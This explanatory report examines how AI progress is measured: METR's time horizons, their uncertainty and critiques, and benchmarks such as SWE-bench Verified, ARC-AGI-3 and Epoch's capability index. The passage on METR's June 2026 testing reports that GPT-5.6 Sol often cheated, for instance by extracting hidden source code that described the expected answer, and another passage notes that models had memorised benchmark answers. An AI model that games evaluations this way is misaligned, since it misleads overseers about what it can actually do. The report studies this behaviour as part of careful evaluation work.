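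Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of starting year. Kwa and colleagues took a horizon of one working month, 167 hours, as a milestone, which is 3.8 doublings from Opus 4.6's 12 hours. Counting from February 2026, a model would reach it in January 2027 at 89 days per doubling, in June 2027 at 131 days, and in the spring of 2028 at 207 days. An official who reads "the time horizon doubles every X months" therefore needs to know the first year of the data. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mistakenly gives four months as the doubling time in the original plot, which showed seven.

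Another reason to be careful with the fastest rate is technical. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculates the horizons of 26 models without METR's assumption that AI difficulty rises by the same amount each time the human time doubles. Tasks that take people 2 minutes turned out to be almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose about as METR assumes. So a model needs much less improvement to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

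Frontier models crossed this easy stretch mostly in 2024. GPT-4o, released that May, has a horizon of about 5 minutes on the enlarged suite, and the journalist Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives 40 minutes for o1, released that December. A trend line that starts in 2024 includes this jump, so the 89-day doubling time may partly reflect the choice of unit and overstate how much AI progress sped up.

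### How precise a single horizon is

METR estimates uncertainty by resampling. A program draws task families at random, allowing repeats, then tasks within them, then attempts at those tasks, and recalculates the horizon. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. For Opus 4.5 on the original suite, the interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. According to METR's note, it is unknown whether the "true" horizon is 3.5 hours or 6.5. With intervals this wide, it makes little sense to ask whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

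These intervals show how much the result depends on the particular tasks METR used, but they ignore the uncertainty in the human times. An analysis METR published in March (METR, 2026) suggests that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of 4. ErnestScribbler found that including this uncertainty widens the models' intervals by only 14%. A consistent error would matter more. If METR's contractors were all unusually fast or slow, by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3.

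The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon, because most errors affect all models in the same direction. If METR happened to choose tasks that are easy for AI, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get horizons that are too long, but the ratio between them would change little. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The one bias ErnestScribbler could not test is whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make hard tasks look shorter relative to easy ones and change the estimated growth rate.

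Critics of the chart object that only 14 tasks in the original suite take people between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models' horizons mostly fell during 2025. With so few tasks, one or two more successes could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. METR's staff reply that the trend covers six years of models and tasks whose lengths differ by a factor of about 10,000, so an error at one point in the range has little effect on the slope.

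This reply works well for the seven-month figure. From GPT-2's 2 seconds to o3's 110 minutes is nearly 12 doublings. If o3's true horizon were half as long, there would be nearly 11, and the doubling time calculated from these two models would be about a tenth longer. The reply works less well for the recent rates. From GPT-4o's 5 minutes to Opus 4.5's 320 minutes is only six doublings, so halving Opus 4.5's horizon would lengthen the doubling time by a fifth. METR's Tom Cunningham has noted that most of the long tasks have no human baseline, so a consistent error in the researchers' estimates could lead METR to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

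The same critics argue that developers could train their models for the test, since the HCAST paper describes its tasks' topics. METR keeps about 85% of the tasks private and has checked whether the public ones distort the results. For most models, removing the public tasks changes the 50% horizon by 5 to 10%. For Opus 4.6, it cuts the horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model did so well on the RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorized them. METR suspects the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

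### What the revisions changed

In late 2025, METR estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at 289 minutes. In January 2026, the enlarged suite raised the estimate to 320 minutes and narrowed the interval, with the upper end falling from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. The correction in March lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, which would put Opus 4.5 no lower than 256 minutes. All of these values are well inside the original interval, so the revisions are no larger than METR had warned they might be.

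Horizons can also change when the tasks stay the same. In January METR replaced its own testing software with Inspect, a program from the UK AI Security Institute, and ran five models on the old tasks with both. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes with Inspect, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. Some of this is chance, but METR found that o3 and GPT-4o performed slightly better with the old software. METR first reported a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but its January table lists 2 hours 53 minutes on the old tasks.

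The mistake that METR corrected in March was a penalty on steep curves in its curve-fitting program, which made every curve slightly too flat. A flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. For weak models, METR has plenty of longer tasks that the models fail, and these failures keep the curve in place. It has few such tasks for strong models, so their estimated horizons came out too long. A 20% cut in the horizon is about a third of one doubling, or roughly a month of progress if the horizon doubles every 89 days.

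METR also tested how other choices would affect its strongest model at the time, Opus 4.6.

| Choice | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Treat every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| Adjust for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Use private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Use private tasks only and adjust for errors | 5 h 20 min |

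The model in the second row is at least as good as Opus 4.6 at everything, yet its 50% horizon is three hours shorter. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails at very easy tasks, and the formula can account for these failures only by flattening the whole curve, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. With perfect results on short tasks, the curve becomes steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubles to more than 2 hours. A change in the 50% horizon alone can therefore mislead readers about whether a model has improved.

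Adjusting for errors in human times lowers the result because METR often overestimated the lengths of the tasks that look longest. METR is very uncertain about the size of this reduction, which could be anywhere from zero to 60%. Most of the alternatives it tried would shorten the horizons of recent models, but counting failed human attempts would lengthen them, so the errors partly offset each other.

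### Where the tasks run out

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs both tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. In a February progress report, METR (2026) acknowledged that the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less and that it had to build longer ones. The January update had raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but only 5 of the 31 had human baselines, and none of the tasks took more than 30 hours. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which is why the upper end of its interval is 66 hours. Lee reports that METR's David Rein urged people on Twitter to take the warnings about "extremely noisy" measurements literally.

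When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. By early September, METR had added no more models, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were among those without a published time horizon.

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the length of tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can complete and got three very different estimates, depending on how it counted the model's cheating attempts. METR defines cheating as exploiting a flaw in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, for instance, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard harness. METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, but it also calculated the estimate with them left out and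 with them counted as successes.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | |

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which left almost nothing to limit the estimate from above. Its interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. Counting the attempts as failures could underestimate the model, because it might have been able to solve those tasks honestly. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied mainly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, and on the long-term trend, to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research.

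METR revised its tests again in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results for capabilities that could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America, which relays an article in *MIT Technology Review*, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse when the work calls for judgment. In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them found none useful.

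## What the time horizon is taken to mean

METR's chart has reached a far wider audience than the paper behind it. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), some readers take it as proof that machines will soon do most of what skilled people can do, others see it as a sign of coming catastrophe, and chief executives have changed company strategy with it in mind. But METR did not measure how many jobs AI could displace or how likely an AI takeover is. A February 2026 explainer in *MIT Technology Review*, which METR recommended as "particularly nuanced", called the chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI". Sydney Von Arx, a member of METR's technical staff, told the magazine that people were "reading too much into the graph".

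Most of the corrections below come from a note about the misreadings, which one of the METR paper's main authors wrote a month before the explainer.

### Hours of human work

METR's note defines the time horizon as the amount of serial human labor (one person's work, step after step) that a model can replace with a 50% success rate. A 12-hour horizon therefore refers to work that would take a person 12 hours. Models are usually much faster than people at the tasks they solve, so officials can't infer from the horizon how long an agent can run unsupervised or how long a result will take.

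It also matters whose time is measured. METR's testers were skilled, but they were new to the tasks. On some issues from METR's own software, the engineers who maintained that software were 5 to 18 times faster than contractors. A job that takes a contractor five hours might therefore take a maintainer between 17 minutes and an hour. An agency that wants to know whether a model could replace its experienced staff should consider the shorter times.

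Much of Nathan Witkin's argument in *Against the METR graph* concerns these human times. METR found the HCAST testers mainly through its employees' professional networks, and they made 286 successful attempts at 97 tasks, about three per task. METR paid them $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, but the speed bonus went only to the fastest person on each task. Witkin argues that most testers therefore earned more by working slowly. Epoch AI, in an essay written soon after the paper came out, describes nearly the opposite incentive, to guess quickly or give up and move on to tasks that paid better. METR's review of 50 recordings partly supports Witkin on short tasks. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, testers spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

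METR usually replies that an error affecting all the human times by the same factor would change every horizon but not the growth rate. Witkin answers that the error probably varies with task length. A novice and an expert need about the same time for a task of a few seconds, but on a long task the expert may be many times faster. Using experts' times would then shorten the long horizons most and lengthen the estimated doubling time.

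Witkin is right about the direction of the effect, and a rough calculation gives its size. From GPT-2 in February 2019 to o3 in April 2025, the horizon in the paper doubled 11.7 times in 74 months, or once every 6.3 months. If GPT-2's 2 seconds are correct but an expert would need only a fifth of o3's 110 minutes, the horizon doubled 9.4 times, or once every 7.9 months. If the expert would need only an eighteenth of the 110 minutes, the doubling time is 9.8 months. Horizons would still grow 2.3-fold a year at that rate, so this objection does not support Witkin's conclusion that the graph "cannot be saved". He also expects the uncertainty in the human times to be enormous, but ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found that including it made the models' intervals only 14% wider.

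Witkin also worries that models have seen the answers. He could identify 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the paper. Of those, eleven have public solutions and another ten have public tasks. METR found that most horizons change by 5 to 10% without the public tasks, which partly addresses this concern, though perhaps not for private tasks whose solutions exist elsewhere.

A more basic objection is that human time may be the wrong measure of difficulty. *The latest AI scaling graph*, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote with Ernest Davis, praises METR's tasks and technical report but calls the reliance on human time flawed. Some evidence supports the objection. Fithian found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. METR's note mentions SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance software jobs on which OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's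 success. Price should roughly follow the hours an engineer needs, and the note's author does not know why it failed to predict success. Human time works well as a measure across METR's tasks because they range from seconds to many hours, but it may predict very little over a narrower range or on someone else's tasks.

### Handing over a shorter task

METR also says in its note that staff cannot delegate every task shorter than the horizon to a model. The model fails half the time on tasks at the horizon, and some work, especially where mistakes are serious or hard to spot, is worth automating only if the success rate is 98% or more.

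The curve for Claude Opus 4.5 in the previous section gives an idea of how much the required success rate matters.

| Success rate required | Task length on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes |
| 95% | 2 minutes |
| 98% | 22 seconds |

The last three rows are rough because they extend the formula beyond what METR reports. Even the 80% value is not a fully separate measurement, because it comes from the same curve as the 50% value. Epoch AI made the same kind of extrapolation for the best model of early 2025, which had a horizon of about an hour, and got less than a minute at 99%.

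Epoch AI notes that METR's human testers completed only about half of the one-hour tasks. Many of them failed because they lacked the right expertise, were interrupted or got bored, so their success rate does not show that a 50% standard is fair to the models. An employer would expect people to succeed at more than half of the tasks in their own jobs.

Reliability was also the issue in May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and the forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that the model had "broken" it. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR had run out of hard tasks only by the 50% standard, and that there was still plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95%. He added that a graph requiring only 50% success does not measure reliable performance at all.

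METR publishes 80% horizons as well as 50% horizons. In the original paper, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter, so at seven months per doubling, models reached 80% reliability at a given task length about 14 to 18 months after they reached 50%. The gap has since grown for some models. On the original suite, GPT-5's 80% horizon was 5.5 times shorter than its 50% horizon, and Opus 4.5's was nearly 11 times shorter. Anyone who needs dependable results would therefore have seen less progress between those two models than the headline 50% figures suggest.

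A 50% success rate can still be very useful if checking is quick. Suppose a task takes an employee four hours, and checking the model's attempt takes 15 minutes. If the employee does the task by hand whenever the model fails, the task takes an average of 15 minutes plus half of four hours, or 2 hours 15 minutes. If checking takes two hours, the average is four hours and the model saves no time. METR's horizon doesn't include checking time, so an official has to find that out separately for each kind of work.

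### Work outside METR's tests

The horizon is measured mostly on software and research tasks. METR later applied the same method to other fields and found fairly similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. The note attributes this partly to poor perception. At that ratio, a model with a five-hour horizon in software would have one of 3 to 7.5 minutes for visual computer use. The note also estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about 2 minutes.

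METR defends the trend by arguing that it has much the same shape in other domains, even where time horizons are shorter. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, by Philip Fox, cites METR's findings of exponential patterns in mathematics, science, computer use and autonomous driving. If the time horizon for computer use is 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and doubles every seven months, as software's does, it would need 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or three to four years, to reach software's current level. That delay may matter more to an official responsible for office work than the shape of the curve.

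Epoch AI points out that the choice of field can produce absurd results. A similar analysis of chess would have given computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days, but those figures would not have helped anyone predict when computers would write software.

Kwa and colleagues also listed five ways in which METR's tasks differ from most real software work. A program scores every task, so there is little need for judgment. No other agents are involved, few tasks have important resource limits, few penalize a single mistake, and the environment rarely changes unless the model changes it. To study the effect of such differences, they defined 16 "messiness" factors, such as a changing environment, and used them to score each task that takes people at least a minute. Witkin stresses that no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half and thinks this should have been METR's main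 result.

Kwa and colleagues reported that models did worse on messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves of METR's task set, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. This is a good answer to the claim that models improve only on tidy problems, but a weaker one to Witkin, because even the messier tasks had to be suitable for automatic scoring. The note also acknowledges that developers can train models on any automatically scored task, so METR would need tasks more realistic than the developers' own training material to avoid overestimating real-world performance.

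The November 2026 revision by Kinniment and colleagues tests some of what was missing. Models failed to design useful AI evaluations and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to *MIT Technology Review*, as relayed by Newsroom America, developers have made large gains in coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Such rewards are harder to give when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction.

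Even a task that looks short and easy may depend on information the model doesn't have. In its essay, Epoch AI asked why models with one-hour horizons had not automated most one-hour tasks, given that most emails take far less than an hour to write. It attributed this partly to the narrow range of METR's tasks and to reliability, but also to the way real tasks are bundled together. To answer an email about a possible job, even a model that writes well has to know whether the recipient is interested and what their schedule looks like. Following up on a conversation requires knowing what was said. A company could fairly easily give a model access to calendars, but to supply the rest it would have to record in-person conversations, which would obviously raise privacy problems.

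### Doubling the horizon and doubling automation

A model whose time horizon doubles may need human help half as often. According to METR's note, this does not halve the human work, because the remaining failures are probably more complicated. For example, a project might need ten interventions of 30 minutes each, or five hours in all. With a better model, it might need five of 50 minutes each, which is still just over four hours. To calculate the saving, researchers would have to record how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking results and doing parts of the work themselves.

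In a 2025 randomized trial, METR directly measured how much time AI saved software developers. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing errors and adding features, from large open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools from early 2025, mostly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

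The people in the trial already knew their code, like the maintainers who were much faster than METR's contractors, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could replace about an hour of a newcomer's work, had less to offer them. A reader of the chart might well have expected it to help, because its horizon was about an hour at the time.

The slowdown is now a historical result about early-2025 tools. METR began a larger follow-up later that year and reported in February 2026 that returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. By then, many developers didn't want to do certain tasks without AI, so they didn't submit them to the study. AI may have helped most on these tasks, so METR thought the true speedup was probably larger and decided to change the study's design.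 Both intervals include zero, and the follow-up is stronger evidence that the trial had become hard to run than that AI sped up work by any particular amount.

What people believe still differs from what researchers can measure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the main results. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because employees answered with little thought and because speeding up one employee does not speed up the whole company equally. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between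 March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

Companies have also begun to report how often agents complete real work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. So in October, agents succeeded half the time on tasks of roughly two hours, whereas METR's lowest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June was 11.3 hours. The success rate also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that runs finished models.

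Agents still improved quickly on this real work. They did better in October on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the task length at which they succeeded 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months. OpenAI estimated the task lengths and success rates itself, but at this fairly low success rate, its data match the growth in METR's time horizons much better than they match the horizons themselves.

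The comparison is less favorable at high success rates. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compares company data with METR-style horizons he extrapolates from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. METR did not measure these extrapolated horizons, so the ratios reflect error in the extrapolation as much as in the chart. Some internal tasks may also be impossible, and if a fifth were, even a perfect model could not do better than 80%. Still, an official would be unwise to use METR's figures as estimates of what agents reliably do inside a company.

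### Philip Fox's advice to watch the slope

Fox wrote his explainer in early 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 led the chart, because he had found no basic, non-technical one for policymakers. He suggests that an official with time for only one indicator should arguably choose this chart, and should watch its slope more than the latest point. METR's note supports the focus on slope. Its author considers the long-run doubling time of six to seven months one of the paper's most important results, and the exact horizon of any one model much less important.

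METR's interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. At seven months per doubling, that range covers 3.7 doublings, or more than two years of progress, which is too much for someone planning around a date to ignore. Fox says it doesn't matter whether the best model's true horizon is 12 or 16 hours, and he is right about those two numbers, because the difference between them equals only about three months of progress.

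He also expects that, if the trend continues, models will be able to handle "week-long" tasks by 2028. Tasks that take a month would follow one year later, and tasks that take a year would follow in 2031. He doesn't show the calculation, but the dates match a time horizon that starts at 12 hours in February 2026 and doubles every seven months, with weeks, months and years counted as round-the-clock work. METR, however, counts a month as 167 working hours, which is about one week of round-the-clock work.

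| Task | Round-the-clock hours | Date | Working hours | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 168 | spring 2028 | 40 | early 2027 |
| One month | 730 | mid-2029 | 167 | spring 2028 |
| One year | 8,760 | autumn 2031 | 2,000 | mid-2030 |

An official who reads "week-long" as an ordinary working week would expect the milestone more than a year later than the trend implies. The trend may not hold, either. Marcus compares such forecasts to assuming that a baby who doubles in weight in four months will keep doubling until college. Growth could also speed up. METR's note mentions a forecasting model in which changing one uncertain assumption about future doublings moves the predicted arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

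Fox also says the evidence suggests that progress has accelerated since 2024, to a doubling time of around 3.5 months, though he notes in a footnote that the 80% horizons are more ambiguous. The Anthropic assessment provides some support, but METR cautions that its estimate may be exaggerated because it relies on easily checked tasks and because growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Fithian's result suggests that part of the speedup on the chart comes from the easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. Lee concluded in April 2026 that nobody could tell whether the acceleration of the preceding months was real or a statistical artifact. The evidence that the trend is fast is much stronger than the evidence that it has recently changed, and officials who track the slope month by month will mostly see noise.

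Fox also warned that METR's tasks would soon be too short to measure the best models, and within months they were. This limits his main advice, which is to follow the slope of the trend, because doing so requires new data points.

The explainer is least convincing about very long horizons. Fox suggests that a model with a year-long horizon might be able to solve any task a person can solve in the same field, since people could split larger problems into year-long pieces. Epoch AI had already pointed out that, by the same logic, a model that could do every one-second task could do everything. That is absurd, because someone has to divide the work, carry information between the pieces and find out which piece went wrong. METR's tasks don't test this. None involves repeated exchanges with a person, so according to the note there is no right answer to whether a model with a three-year horizon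 could replace someone on a three-year project with normal supervision, or with none.

Fox watches software in particular because AI companies could use better coding agents to build better AI, which would speed up progress in every other field. This was partly a prediction, and METR's findings at Anthropic have since given it some support. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration there to the use of AI, with a great deal of uncertainty. But staff told METR that research advanced mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous contributions. Coding ability is therefore a reasonable early indicator of faster AI research, but the time horizon alone can't show how much of that research still depends on people.

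## Benchmark scores and Epoch's capability index

A benchmark score is harder to interpret than a school mark, though the familiar percent format makes it seem easier to understand than a time horizon. Parents know roughly what a school exam covered and trust the teacher to mark it correctly. Few officials know how hard a benchmark's problems are, what software the model had to work with, or how many of the official answers are wrong, all of which affect the score. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* adds that average accuracy reveals little about where a model fails or how its abilities carry over to other work.

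### SWE-bench Verified and its faulty tests

AI companies have routinely reported scores on SWE-bench Verified when they release models, and official documents, including a White House report, also cite the benchmark. It consists of 500 programming problems, each taken from a real issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the issue and the code from before the fix, and must write the fix. A program then runs tests that the model was not given, and the model solves the problem only if its code passes all of them.

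In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) offers flaws in the remaining problems, rather than their difficulty, as an explanation. OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%).

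In 49 of the problems, the tests require details that a correct solution doesn't need. One test checks for a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 26, the tests check for features the description leaves out. For example, one description covers a single bug, but its tests come from a code change that fixed three. The other seven have miscellaneous flaws.

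The 59.4% figure is a share of the problems OpenAI audited, though it is easy to misquote as a share of the whole benchmark. OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model kept failing, which are the most likely to have overly strict tests. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 problems. If nobody can solve them fairly, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, and the best model was already within three points of that.

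Models can exceed this limit if they have seen the answers, and SWE-bench Verified's problems and solutions are public. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those 31 account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the whole gain of the previous six months. Policymakers therefore can't tell from the score whether a model gained a few points by programming better or by remembering more.

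OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but that benchmark has similar problems. According to NeuronFeed, OpenAI later found serious flaws in about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks.

### FrontierMath Tier 4 before and after its correction

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI, which commissioned FrontierMath, rounds this to 98% in its launch announcement.

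The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43.

The correction explains very little of the rise. If 42% of the Tier 4 problems were faulty and the best model of July 2025 lost the point on every one of them, its 5% score would have come entirely from the other 58%. That corresponds to about 9% on a test without errors, still far below 97.6%.

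Errors matter much more for strong models. Under the same worst-case assumption, even a perfect mathematician could not have scored above 58% on the old version. Officials following the old scores might have seen progress level off and concluded that AI had reached its limit in mathematics. (The 17 of 48 problems that AI models had solved by January 2026 don't belong on the same trend line either, because that count combines the successes of all models.)

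Astra scored 97.6%, missing about one problem, and Epoch AI has declared Tier 4 saturated. This took fourteen months, near the short end of the one to three years that Epoch AI says benchmarks usually take to saturate.

### ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, reports two scores for Astra from the day it launched, 62.7% and 99.9%. It used the same model and games for both but changed the harness.

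ARC Prize's Standard harness discards the model's private reasoning between moves and keeps only the notes the model writes down. The Provider Adapter harness preserves that reasoning and condenses the history when it gets too long, using features that OpenAI built for its models.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
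| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores also come from different effort settings. At the same high setting, Astra scores 54.8% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, so the harness alone accounts for a 45-point difference. Astra also scores higher with the Provider Adapter at reasoning effort "none" than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% run cost less too, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

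OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported the effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness kept its reasoning and condensed its history. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support OpenAI's explanation.

Many news reports nonetheless compared Astra's 99.9% with a score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, published by the technology site TNW, acknowledges that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness and that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. With the Standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is still an eightfold increase in a few months, but the mistaken comparison implies a nearly thirteenfold one.

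ARC Prize now publishes both scores because they have different uses. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models on equal terms. The other score is more useful to an official who wants to know what people can do with a product, since OpenAI uses the same memory features in ChatGPT.

OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. ARC Prize states that humans can solve all of the games, but the score also depends on efficiency, so solving every game doesn't guarantee 100%. At 62.7%, Astra may already have been better than the average tester.

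### How the index combines benchmarks

Because single benchmarks saturate quickly, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which Epoch AI developed with researchers at Google DeepMind and with funding from the company.

The method gives each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. It then predicts a model's score on a benchmark with this formula:

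score = σ(α(C − D))

The function σ is the same S-shaped (logistic) curve that METR uses. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve, so scores on a benchmark with a steep slope go from very low to very high within a narrow range of ability.

In an invented example, model A has an ability of 140 and model B has an ability of 150. The easy benchmark has a difficulty of 130 and a slope of 0.1, and the hard one has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. On the easy benchmark, model A should score σ(0.1 × 10) = σ(1), or 73%.

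| | Model A (ability 140) | Model B (ability 150) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmark | 73% | 88% |
| Hard benchmark | 12% | 50% |

Model B is 10 points more capable than model A. B has a modest-looking lead of 15 percentage points on the easy benchmark but scores four times as high as A on the hard one. Officials who saw only one of these comparisons would get very different impressions depending on which one it was.

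The formula also works in reverse. A model with a score of p on a benchmark has this ability:

C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α

Suppose model A was tested only on the easy benchmark and scored 73%, while model B was tested only on the hard one and scored 50%. Then A's ability is 130 + ln(0.73/0.27)/0.1, or about 140, and B's is 150. The index can therefore rank two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models connect the two benchmarks.

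Epoch AI doesn't know the difficulties and slopes in advance, so a computer searches for the combination of abilities, difficulties and slopes that brings the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. This takes a lot of data. With only two models and two benchmarks, the formula could match almost any set of four scores, so a good match wouldn't show that the formula was right. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. These covered only about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark, but there were about five times as many scores as values to estimate.

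The scale needs two fixed points. Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, because only the difference between C and D matters. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope would also change nothing. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The original paper set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older benchmark, to zero, and GPT-5's ability on that scale was 2.65.

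By October 2026, the index covered 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Benchmarks differ greatly in difficulty. In Epoch AI's data, for example, GPT-5 mini, which scores about 142 on the index, got 78% on a mock version of an American mathematics competition for school students and 19% on an early-2025 set of FrontierMath problems.

### How fast the index has grown

Epoch AI found that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that. It has also published separate rates for two types of model, which are not a revision of those figures. Reasoning models have raised the best score by 14 points a year since September 2024, while models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year.

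The original paper's evidence for an acceleration was fairly weak. Ho and colleagues found that growth after April 2024 was 1.95 times as fast as before, but their rule counted only a doubling as an acceleration, so the real data narrowly missed the threshold. When they tried the rule on simulated data in which progress never sped up, it wrongly detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average.

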